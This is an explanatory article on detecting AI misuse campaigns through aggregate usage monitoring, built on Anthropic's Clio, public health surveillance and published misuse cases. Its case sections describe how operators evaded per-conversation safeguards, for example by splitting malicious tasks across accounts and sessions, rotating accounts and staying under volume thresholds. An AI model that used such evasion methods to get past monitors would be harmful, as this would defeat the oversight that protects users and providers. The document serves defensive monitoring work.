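# Population-level surveillance of AI model usage for emerging misuse

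## What is population-level surveillance of model usage?

Population-level surveillance of model usage means looking for misuse of an AI model in the counts and groupings of many conversations, rather than in the content of any single one. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly check for misuse one request or conversation at a time. Health departments have long faced a similar problem with disease, because a doctor can learn almost nothing about an epidemic from one patient with a cough. They have built statistical systems to monitor whole cities for unusual rises in symptoms.

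Checking conversations one at a time can miss abuse that is visible only across many of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Many different accounts were asking Claude for keywords on the same topic to help web pages rank in search engines. Marketing staff make such requests every day, and none of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. But a tool that sorts conversations by subject had grouped them into one large cluster. Staff then investigated the accounts behind the cluster, found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, and removed them for breaking the rule against coordinated abuse.

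The tool, Clio, has a model summarise each conversation and then groups similar summaries. It has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024).

### From one request to a campaign

A request is one message to a model, including any accompanying text or files. A conversation is a series of requests and answers in which the model can see the earlier ones. An account is the identity under which someone sends requests and, often, pays for them. Accounts do not correspond one to one with people, because a software company may route requests from thousands of customers through a single account, and one spammer may hold hundreds of accounts. A misuse campaign is a set of misuses of a model that share a purpose or method and span many requests, conversations or accounts.

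A single-conversation monitor is a classifier or model that judges one request or conversation without seeing any other. It is fast and can stop an answer before the user reads it. Such a monitor is enough when someone asks outright for help with a nerve agent. It fails against the keyword network, and a better classifier would fail too, because the spammers and an honest marketer can send identical requests. No monitor that sees only the request can tell them apart, so a stricter one would block the marketer along with the spammers.

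Population-level surveillance measures how many conversations of a given kind arrive in a day, how many accounts they come from, and how those counts compare with an ordinary day. Its basic unit is the usage cluster, a set of conversations grouped by similar content or purpose. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests a standard monitor of single requests alongside a cross-account monitor, which groups related activity from different accounts and evaluates the group as a whole. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but that total does not show how many separate operators were behind them.

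The idea of monitoring usage patterns is older than the current chatbots. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable ‘Artificial Intelligence as a Service’*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) at the University of Cambridge proposed it for cloud services that recognise faces, transcribe speech or translate text. Providers already count requests to these services for billing, and the group suggested using the same records for "misuse indicators", meaning criteria of customer behaviour that call for a closer look. For example, a customer who runs a great many different faces through a recognition service may be surveilling a population, even though processing each picture is routine. To catch unforeseen risks, they proposed comparing a customer's usage with its own past and with other customers' usage, much as network security staff look for odd traffic when they suspect an intrusion. The comparison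 between customers assumes that most of them behave properly, and they warned that the results would often only be indicative of misuse.

In 2021, Javadi, Norval and colleagues developed the proposal into a taxonomy in *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*. It separates indicators of known traits of misuse from those meant to discover unknown patterns, and analysis of one customer from analysis across all customers. It also lists circumvention among the things a provider should consider for each indicator. The researchers tried out two indicators. Clustering numerical descriptions of faces showed promise for estimating how many different people a customer was processing, and clustering customers' usage patterns revealed common behaviour and anomalies.

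A chatbot is harder to monitor than a face service for two reasons. First, a face service does a few fixed tasks that a provider can count, while a language model takes free text, so somebody must first decide which conversations are of the same kind. Second, most of the Cambridge indicators treat the individual customer as the suspect. The 2020 paper noted one exception, that attempts to reverse-engineer a model might require coordination across a range of accounts, but left it for future research. In a campaign spread over hundreds of accounts, each account might look normal on its own. Epidemiologists also work with short free-text notes about people who are individually unremarkable.

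### Syndromic surveillance

Health departments have traditionally learned of outbreaks from doctors and laboratories, who report diagnosed cases of certain diseases or call when they see something unusual, but diagnosis takes time. In 1993, a parasite in Milwaukee's water supply, *Cryptosporidium*, made more than 400,000 people ill. Investigators later found that sales of over-the-counter diarrhoea medicine had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew of the outbreak, according to *Syndromic Surveillance* in Issues in Science and Technology. The reasoning went that the city might have prevented thousands of infections if someone had been watching those sales.

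Syndromic surveillance routinely tracks early, unconfirmed signs of illness and looks for unusual rises. People who fall ill tend to stay at home first, then buy something at the pharmacy, then see a doctor with vague symptoms, and a laboratory identifies the disease only days later. Each step leaves a record. In *Syndromic Surveillance* (2004), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Kelly Henning of New York City's health department lists the sources these systems use, including emergency department complaints, ambulance calls, laboratory test orders, school absences and animal deaths. Software or staff sort the complaints into broad syndromes, typically respiratory, gastrointestinal, rash, neurological and sepsis. A statistical method then compares each day's count with its baseline, the count expected if nothing unusual is happening. The time gained is the number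 of days between when the count of early symptoms passes a set threshold and when confirmed diagnoses would have revealed the outbreak.

Henning notes that officials were already planning for early detection in 1998, but the anthrax attacks of 2001, when someone sent spores through the US mail, sped up adoption across the country. Early treatment matters greatly after such a release, but the first patients look like people with ordinary respiratory infections. Federal preparedness money followed, and soon nearly all states and large cities were at least planning a system. The national programme that grew out of this now receives data from 85% of US emergency departments, often within 24 hours of a visit, according to CDC's *About NSSP*. Hospitals send the complaint, diagnosis codes, some patient characteristics and a location, with identifying details removed.

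The method is poorly suited to the kind of attack that popularised it. Daniel Sosin of the CDC told Relias Media's *Syndromic surveillance* that it was most useful for large outbreaks and "not very practical" for detecting 11 cases of inhalational anthrax. Eleven extra people with flu-like symptoms would go unnoticed among the thousands who have flu. Clio has the same limitation. It finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is no use for a single example of extreme misuse.

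When a count passes its threshold, the system raises an alert, which is only a reason to investigate. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, CDC, 2004) states that a statistical deviation from the baseline is not sufficient to define an outbreak. For example, sales of flu medicine rise when pharmacies hold a sale, and absences from work rise in fine spring weather. Even when people really are ill, the count doesn't show which cases are the excess. If a hospital expects 50 cases and sees 55, staff have to look into all 55. Health departments therefore tend to wait a day or two and check other data, then talk to doctors and order laboratory tests, which uses up the time the alert was supposed to save.

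Tamkin and colleagues likewise treat clusters as leads, and Anthropic does not take automated action against accounts based only on a cluster. When Anthropic runs Clio for safety purposes, authorised staff can trace a cluster back to the accounts in it, whereas an epidemiologist looking at pharmacy sales may be unable to identify the patients.

### How far the comparison holds

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies public health ideas to a related problem, tracking reports of AI incidents. These reports are more like diagnosed cases, because something has already gone wrong and someone has recorded it. Usage data come earlier and are much vaguer, so they are closer to emergency department complaints. The table compares the two fields.

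| Public health | Model usage | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visit | Conversation | One automated account can open thousands of conversations in a day |
| Free-text complaint | Conversation summary | A model writes the summary and may misread the conversation |
| Syndrome | Usage cluster | Officials choose the syndromes in advance; clusters come out of the data |
| Postcode | Account group | Postcodes exist before the outbreak; a provider has to work out which accounts belong together |
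| Outbreak | Misuse campaign | The people behind a campaign can change it when they notice detection |
| Laboratory confirmation | Account investigation | A test identifies a pathogen; an investigator has to judge purpose |

Most of these differences are matters of degree. Two are more serious.

Model traffic has no natural geography. Infections pass between people who live, work or study near each other, so a map of cases carries information that a total does not, and some of the best outbreak detection methods depend on it. *Early Detection of Disease Outbreaks* (2005) describes a method of this kind, developed by Martin Kulldorff and colleagues and in daily use in New York. The method can only find outbreaks that start locally, and the paper notes that infections caught in the subway are hard to place by home address or hospital. Nearly all model traffic is similarly hard to place, since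 two accounts in one campaign may connect from different continents, or appear to. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), about rival laboratories that trained their own models on Claude's answers, describes a proxy service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

A provider can group accounts by other kinds of similarity instead of distance. In one of those campaigns, the accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. But someone has to choose the measure of similarity, and that choice limits what the system can find. If a provider groups accounts by payment card, a campaign that uses a new card for each account will show up as unrelated accounts that each look harmless. Grouping by the meaning of the text would link those accounts, but it would also include innocent users who ask for the same thing.

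The other serious difference is that people who misuse models react to detection, whereas a virus does not. The proxy services replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them and mixed the illicit requests with unrelated customers' traffic. Last year's detection rate is a fair guide to next year's for disease outbreaks, but it may not be for misuse campaigns.

### Measuring whether alerts are any good

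Evaluations of outbreak detection often use four measures, which also apply to model traffic with little change. In a hypothetical month, a provider checks 10,020 usage clusters, 20 of which come from misuse campaigns, one per campaign.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters from a campaign | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless clusters | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 116 | 9,904 | 10,020 |

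Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real campaigns that the system detects, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless clusters that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real. Despite the low false positive rate, it is only 16 of 116, or about 14%, so about six out of seven investigations would find nothing.

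The system is not especially bad. Campaigns are rare, and rarity alone produces the low figure. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of clusters that belong to campaigns, then

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

and as *p* shrinks towards zero, so does the result. With two campaigns in the month instead of twenty, and the same detector, fewer than 2% of alerts would be real. Buehler and colleagues draw the same conclusion about bioterrorism: as long as an attack is extremely unlikely, the predictive value of an alert for one will stay near zero. Health departments put up with this partly because the same alerts also turn up natural outbreaks, which are worth knowing about. A provider would want similar side benefits, such as finding ordinary spam networks while it looks for something worse.

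Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would cut the false alerts in the example from 100 to 10 and raise the predictive value to about 62%, provided that the system still caught 16 campaigns. Usually it would not, because the simple way to get fewer false alerts is to raise the threshold, and a higher threshold misses more real campaigns. Even a 0.1% rate produces frequent false alarms when many systems run at once. If each of the roughly 3,000 counties in the United States ran one system that gave a false alarm once in a thousand days, about three counties would have a false alarm on any given day, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Clio has sorted a sample of Claude conversations into thousands of clusters, and a provider that tested 3,000 of them daily at that rate would also get about three false alarms a day.

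Timeliness is how early in an outbreak or campaign the alert comes, which the table of counts doesn't show. Buehler and colleagues measure it more strictly, from exposure to the start of a public health intervention, so delays in data transfer and investigation count against the system as well as delays in statistical detection. Timeliness also trades off against the other measures. Analysing a week of data instead of a day makes it easier to tell a real rise from noise, but it delays the alert. If a spam network does all its work in four days, an alert on the seventh comes too late to stop it but still counts as a detection in the table.

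## Which misuse campaigns show only in aggregate?

AI providers publish accounts of some of the misuse campaigns they shut down. The most useful detail for judging whether population-level surveillance works is what first made staff investigate, but providers often leave it out. If it was a usage cluster or an unusual volume of traffic, staff found the campaign through aggregate data. If it was a tip from a journalist, the case shows that such campaigns exist, but not that anyone could have found this one in aggregate data.

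### Three cases found with Clio

The best evidence comes from Tamkin and colleagues, who report the first clue in each of their three cases. The first clue to the search-engine spammers was a cluster of keyword requests, none of which broke the rules.

In the second case, Clio grouped a large number of conversations from many accounts that used the same complicated prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a single-conversation monitor could in principle have flagged them all. Grouping them also revealed that the accounts were working together. Anthropic removed the accounts for this coordination, though it doesn't generally remove an account for one violation of this kind.

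In the third case, a large amount of traffic from several accounts suggested violations, and staff then found that the account holders were reselling access to Claude. A reseller's customers can ask about anything, so their conversations need not resemble one another.

Some of these networks used formats that would have got past a simple search for matching text. Clio caught them because it groups conversations by meaning. But Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many accounts were involved, or how long each network had been running when Clio found it. So the cases show that clustering can find campaigns, but not how early it finds them.

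### High-volume networks

Other published campaigns fall into four broad types, and the largest are networks that send enormous numbers of requests. Most of these networks practise illicit distillation. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger model's answers, and laboratories routinely do it with their own models. It becomes illicit when a rival collects the answers covertly, in bulk and without permission.

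In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories that had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It published an approximation of one of their prompts, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with real data and complete reasoning. Any office worker might write such a prompt, but the campaign becomes recognisable when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

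Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. The distillation numbers had grown by then. Alibaba alone accounted for more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured. The last column of this table divides some of the published totals by accounts and days.

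| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

An account that sends six or thirteen requests a day looks like an ordinary customer, and a per-account limit strict enough to stop Moonshot or Xiaomi would lock out a great many honest users. Only the total number of requests is unusual, and computing it requires linking the accounts first. These daily averages probably understate how many requests each account sent while it was active, because the networks kept replacing banned accounts.

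Anthropic looks for irregular metadata that marks accounts as belonging to proxy services, which resell access, and then tries to attribute the traffic to one organisation. It doesn't say which signal first exposed each laboratory. Many of the requests were suspicious on their own because they tried to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. Anthropic has classifiers that look for such attempts, so a monitor that checks one conversation at a time could have found part of this traffic.

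Linking accounts doesn't necessarily isolate a campaign either. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Timing can help identify a campaign. Anthropic detected the laboratory MiniMax while it was still harvesting answers. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also rush to try a new model, so the move would mean little in the overall counts and stands out only among accounts already linked to one another.

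Providers other than Anthropic have also reported this. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, three leading American developers disclosed large-scale extraction in February 2026, and OpenAI told a congressional committee about harvesting by DeepSeek employees.

High volume can also hide fraud. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played many of the supposed singles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app. No single exchange revealed that customers were paying to talk to personas they believed were human, so this comes close to a harm that exists only in aggregate.

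However, Anthropic doesn't say what first led it to the studio. It says nearly all the accounts belonged to proxy networks, which its general checks for account abuse often catch. It may have found the studio through the fraudulent sign-ups before anyone noticed the dating apps.

### Repeated templates

Some campaigns are small but recognisable by the format of their requests. One operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to write fake news in Bengali in support of a party that lost power in 2024. A program requested the material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 picture descriptions. The known output is at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. That is three or four batches per account, too few for any volume threshold to flag. But 29 accounts that all request the same batch sizes are very unlikely to be unconnected.

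Anthropic says it found this operation through internal investigations, so the template may not have been the first clue. It later built detections around the operation's behaviour because it expected the operator to return with new accounts.

Shared text can also connect accounts that have little else in common. Anthropic linked one influence operation aimed at Iranians to the exiled opposition group MEK. The people behind it shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, but investigators found the same playbook in every workspace. Grouping the accounts by payment card or network address would probably not have connected them.

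A template is weak evidence of purpose, though. An account in Kenya asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets, written to pass as spontaneous public comment, and many of them praised a government minister. The same operator used the same template to advertise shops. Clustering by template would have grouped both kinds of tweet together, and someone would still have had to read them to tell them apart. The first clue was a tip from OpenAI, which had seen related activity on its own platform.

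Sometimes the repetition is visible outside the provider's traffic. A French advertising agency used a single Claude account to fill about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic dates the signs of coordination to a day in September 2025 when the sites published nearly identical articles on the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Anyone watching the open web could have seen this, but a monitor that compares accounts would have had no second account to check.

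### One task spread over accounts

A campaign can also split a harmful task into harmless pieces. The best-known example is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operation targeted roughly 30 organisations, and each technical task looked legitimate when evaluated alone. The operators also claimed to be security testers. Anthropic's only explanation of how it first noticed the operation is that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, which no human could do by hand.

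So persistence, and possibly speed, exposed a campaign that the content of its requests had not. This is good evidence for looking beyond single requests, but weaker evidence for comparing accounts, because Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts there were or whether one alone would have triggered the alert. Staff took another ten days to map the full operation, banning accounts as they found them.

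OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a clearer case of work divided among accounts. OpenAI banned a set of accounts whose Korean-speaking operators were working on malware. Many of the accounts were active in the same narrow time windows, and each kept to one speciality, such as browser extensions or private network servers. Any one of the operators could have passed for a freelance developer. OpenAI places such requests in a "gray zone", where the same words may be innocent or abusive depending on context, and says it therefore focuses on patterns of behaviour instead of isolated interactions. It notes that the activity overlapped with a report by the security firm Trellix, but doesn't say whether the investigation started from that report.

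Splitting up the work does seem to defeat checks on single requests. One Iranian operator spread the development of surveillance software over 16 free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Weapons engineers in Yemen likewise divided their work so that no single session revealed what it was for.

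Not all of these cases need a cross-account monitor. A Russian procurement manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, each mundane, to obtain military and civilian goods despite European export controls. Anthropic mentions only one account, and reading its full history would have been enough to detect the misuse.

Grouping accounts can even hide evidence of misuse. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team in Russia that was building software for attack drones, but eight of the accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. A monitor that judged all nine by their average would have found mostly legitimate programming.

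### A new practice taken up by unconnected people

In the last pattern, separate actors adopt the same method without an organiser. Anthropic states that the hacking operations in its September 2026 report were unconnected, yet several used the same publicly available software for directing groups of AI agents, or software derived from it. In November 2025 the company had described one suspected state group working this way. Less than a year later, it found the method in every class of actor it investigated, from a lone activist using stolen credentials to state spies. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes the same shift from basic prompts to groups of autonomous agents.

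This is how a new practice spreads, and a rising count of such conversations might have shown it early. Anthropic doesn't report seeing such a rise. Its analysts present the trend as a conclusion from separate case studies.

The closest example of surveillance for a shared practice dates from before the 2024 US elections, when Tamkin and colleagues had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, ran Clio on them and passed the clusters to safety staff. Most of the election activity that Anthropic then removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid. Most of these users were presumably unconnected. But staff had chosen the topic in advance, and Tamkin and colleagues don't describe any comparison with a baseline.

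### Where the first clues came from

The influence operations section of the September 2026 report is the best place to count first clues, because Anthropic says it explains there how it found the activity in each case. Two of the nine cases began with outside tips. One was the Kenyan account, and the other was a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that the research project All Eyes on Wagner had reported to the company. Anthropic credits two more to "internal detections" and the remaining five to its investigations. It credits none to a cluster or a volume anomaly, though "internal detections" could include either.

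Monitoring single conversations can also lead investigators to a much larger case. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to several companies' models.

| First clue | Cases |
|---|---|
| Usage cluster | Search-engine keywords; shared role-play prompt |
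| Volume or persistence | Resale of access; 2025 espionage campaign |
| Classifier block | Platform for life scientists |
| Outside tip | Kenyan tweets; Russian operation in the Central African Republic |
| Investigators' lead | French agency's fake news sites |
| Internal work, not specified | Bangladeshi fake news; MEK-linked operation; Yemeni weapons engineers |
| Not given | Most distillation campaigns; dating apps; Korean-language accounts |

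Detection can depend heavily on luck, as some of OpenAI's cases show. A scam network in Cambodia sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, and one message reached an OpenAI investigator. In February 2026, OpenAI described a large Chinese effort to suppress dissent. One user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on the wider operation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Accounts described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) did much the same with their own work reports. One user's reports can reveal more about an operation than a thousand accounts can, but they would not cause a noticeable rise in the number of conversations.

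Google's evidence is even harder to sort by source because the company also investigates break-ins for clients. The May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on those investigations, activity in Google's own Gemini models and other research. The first clue may therefore come from a hacked company's computers rather than from model traffic.

### Which shapes resemble an outbreak

A new form of misuse spreading among unconnected people is the closest match to a disease outbreak. The users are independent, as patients are, and the number of conversations involving the method rises from almost nothing as more people learn it. Comparing each day's count with a baseline works well for detecting this pattern.

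High-volume networks are more like contamination of a water supply, where one source causes a sudden, large excess of cases. The methods should work here too, but one operator controls all the "cases" and can slow them down to stay under a threshold.

Repeated templates, like those in the Bangladeshi batches, can reveal a campaign of almost any size, because even a few matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Laboratories sometimes suspect a common source for the same reason when they find the same rare strain of bacteria in a few patients from different towns. Influence operations in general may be too small to raise traffic noticeably above normal. In October 2026, OpenAI reported an Iranian campaign that had placed or republished nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that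 used ChatGPT* (2026). A hundred articles would not noticeably change the traffic of a service with over a billion weekly users.

Among misuse campaigns, one that splits a task across accounts is least like a disease outbreak. The pieces differ on purpose, so no category of conversation becomes more common. Finding such a campaign depends on linking its accounts, and counting conversations by type doesn't help with that.

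Analysts have used aggregate data to find high-volume networks and repeated templates, which they could detect simply by noticing that many conversations were alike or that a few accounts were very busy. There is no published case in which a rise above a baseline gave the first warning that a new practice was spreading, although this is where outbreak detection should be most useful.

### What published cases leave out

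Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". It describes about 40 cases, whereas it banned millions of accounts in the first half of 2026. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ten cases. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported just over 40 networks in about 20 months.

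This selection could bias the picture in either direction. Spies and propagandists are more interesting to read about than keyword spam, so if clustering mostly catches spam, published cases understate how often clustering works. But reports can't include campaigns that nobody noticed. Distillation on Alibaba's scale is hard to overlook, which may partly explain its prominence.

Providers also almost never report false alarms, the clusters that turned out to be harmless, so outsiders cannot calculate a positive predictive value. One Anthropic search hints at how common false alarms may be. The company searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, a group chosen for being suspicious, and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

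The numbers also lack denominators. Without Anthropic's total traffic, no outsider can tell whether three million exchanges in a day would double the daily count or barely change it. Start dates are often missing too, and they matter because some operations are short. According to CyberInsider, Google's third-quarter report for 2026 describes a criminal who built and launched a large credential theft operation in under six hours. A system that compares daily totals would have raised its alert after the launch.

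Finally, providers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses of distillation, and in February 2026 it used the cases to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which provides some corroboration. But the exchange counts and the judgement about which accounts belonged together come from Anthropic's private logs.

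## How do providers turn millions of conversations into patterns?

Health departments count complaints by sorting them into a short list of syndromes, but no ready-made list covers everything people ask of a language model. A provider can let software find groups in the conversations, or write the categories in advance and have a model sort conversations into them. Anthropic's Clio finds groups. Tamkin and colleagues published most of its prompts and settings, so outsiders can follow its method closely.

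### Clio step by step

Suppose a user asks Claude for five short text messages telling customers that their parcel is on hold until they pay a fee of £1.99. Either a small courier firm or a fraudster might make this request.

A Clio run starts from a sample of traffic, which in the 2024 paper ranged from 25,000 to about 2.3 million conversations. Sampling limits what a run can find. If a campaign accounts for 1,000 of ten million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about ten of them.

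Clio then extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A program can compute some of them directly, such as the number of turns. For others, a small Claude model reads the conversation and answers a question, typically "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The answer is at most two sentences long and leaves out names and other identifying details. The parcel conversation might become "write short text messages telling customers that a parcel is on hold until they pay a small fee". Without the courier's name, requests to imitate different couriers look alike. This makes it easier to group conversations that use the same method of fraud, but harder to spot a campaign that imitates one company.

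The next step, embedding, turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map with 768 dimensions instead of two. The embedding model has learned from a vast number of sentence pairs to place sentences with similar meanings close together. A request for notices about unpaid customs duty would land near the parcel messages even if they shared few words, while a request for a lasagne recipe would land far away.

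Clio groups these points with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Someone chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the program places *k* centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the two steps until the assignments settle. The aim is to make this sum small:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - c_{a(i)} \rVert^2$$

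Here $x_i$ is the position of summary *i*, and $c_{a(i)}$ is the centre of its cluster. The method assigns every conversation to a cluster, even if no centre is close. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that conversations form a continuum rather than separate clumps, so many of the boundaries are partly arbitrary.

Anthropic adjusts *k* to the sample size but keeps the values secret, because they could reveal how small a coordinated campaign must be to blend in with ordinary requests instead of forming its own cluster in Clio.

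A larger Claude model then names each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so the name captures what sets the cluster apart. The parcel conversation might be in a cluster named "Write delivery notifications for customers".

Finally, Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It groups similar cluster names into neighbourhoods of about 40, has Claude propose broader categories for each, merges duplicates, and assigns every cluster to one of the resulting categories. Repeating this might turn 1,000 clusters into 100 categories and then into 10. The delivery cluster might go under "Draft messages to customers" and then under "Create business content". At the top level, a few hundred fraudulent messages would be hidden among ordinary office work, so anyone looking for a new campaign has to check the lowest-level clusters.

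### Accuracy and cost

To test the pipeline, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 known categories such as financial planning. Clio formed its own small clusters, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

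Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as illegal drug manufacturing. The researchers attributed the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to write or describe such material, and partly to overlap between categories such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

Staff also checked real conversations by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests but usually kept the more harmful ones. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in the cluster where Clio had put them.

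These are good results for describing overall usage, but they show little about detecting a new campaign. The artificial test averaged nearly a thousand conversations per category and counted a conversation as correct if it ended up under the right broad heading. Nobody tested whether ten related conversations hidden among 100,000 others would form their own cluster.

The method is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Reading and summarising the conversations accounts for $45 of that. At the same rate, a provider could process a million conversations a day for about $490 a day. They assume an average conversation of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), which is short for automated coding. Just reading a session of 100,000 tokens would cost about 2.5 cents at the same 2024 prices,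 or about fifty times the estimated average cost per conversation.

### Using clusters to find classifier errors

Providers can also use Clio to check the monitors that screen individual conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate 500,000 sampled conversations from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely concerning). For each cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation across clusters was 0.71, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none.

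The clusters where the two measures disagreed were the most useful. A high concern score with few flags suggests that the classifiers are missing conversations they should flag. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they caught only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Many flags with a low concern score suggest false alarms. The classifiers wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, as well as job seekers' CVs, probably because CVs contain personal details. Seeing a whole cluster of wrongly flagged CVs helps engineers recognize a fault they can fix, rather than a random mistake.

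A disagreement doesn't prove which measure is wrong. Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern scores as correct for this purpose, and the scores agreed well with human ratings on 200 conversations (rank correlation 0.84). But both measures judge the content of each conversation, so the search-engine spammers' individually harmless requests would probably have scored low on both. Comparing the measures can improve a single-conversation monitor, but it is unlikely to reveal a campaign of innocent-looking requests.

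### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic has also begun to run Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, for outside researchers. In a pilot in spring 2026, it ran studies designed by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations. The results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions. Some questions worked well on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. The researchers saw only the finished categories, so they couldn't check them against the conversations.

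Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) states the tool's limits more openly than the original paper. Cluster names tend to overstate harm, partly because the prompt calls for clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. Ordinary legal guidance, for example, may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in every one. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each is assigned to only one cluster.

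The most important admission for surveillance is that two runs on the same data "will produce different clusterings", so differences in cluster size can reflect randomness rather than real differences in use. Anthropic runs a separate version of the tool for safety work, according to its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Its published descriptions of that version mention different privacy rules but not a different clustering method, so its clusters presumably vary between runs too.

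### Tools at other companies

OpenAI's published statistics rely mainly on fixed categories. Its public data programme, Signals, uses automated classifiers to sort ChatGPT messages by topic and purpose (OpenAI, 2026). The categories stay the same from month to month, which makes trends easy to follow. But they are broad, such as "writing" and "technical help", and OpenAI updates the data quarterly. The chart of messages by age group plots a 28-day moving average, so if a group's share doubled for a single day, the line would rise by less than 4%. The data are therefore suited to studying how people adopt AI, but not to finding a misuse campaign that might last a week.

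A fixed list of topics can also hide unfamiliar uses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics. It then analyzed them again without a preset list and found between 36 and 53 topics per country. The uses specific to one country showed up in this second analysis.

Microsoft combined the two approaches for its workplace assistant. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) describes how a language model proposed categories from WildChat, product managers added their own, and a classifier then applied the list. The classifier labelled only one user prompt per conversation, so it would miss anything that became clear only later. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, uses a ready-made Google classifier on about 0.25% of prompts. Its *State of AI* (2026) acknowledges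 that a predefined list limits how OpenRouter can categorise new behaviour.

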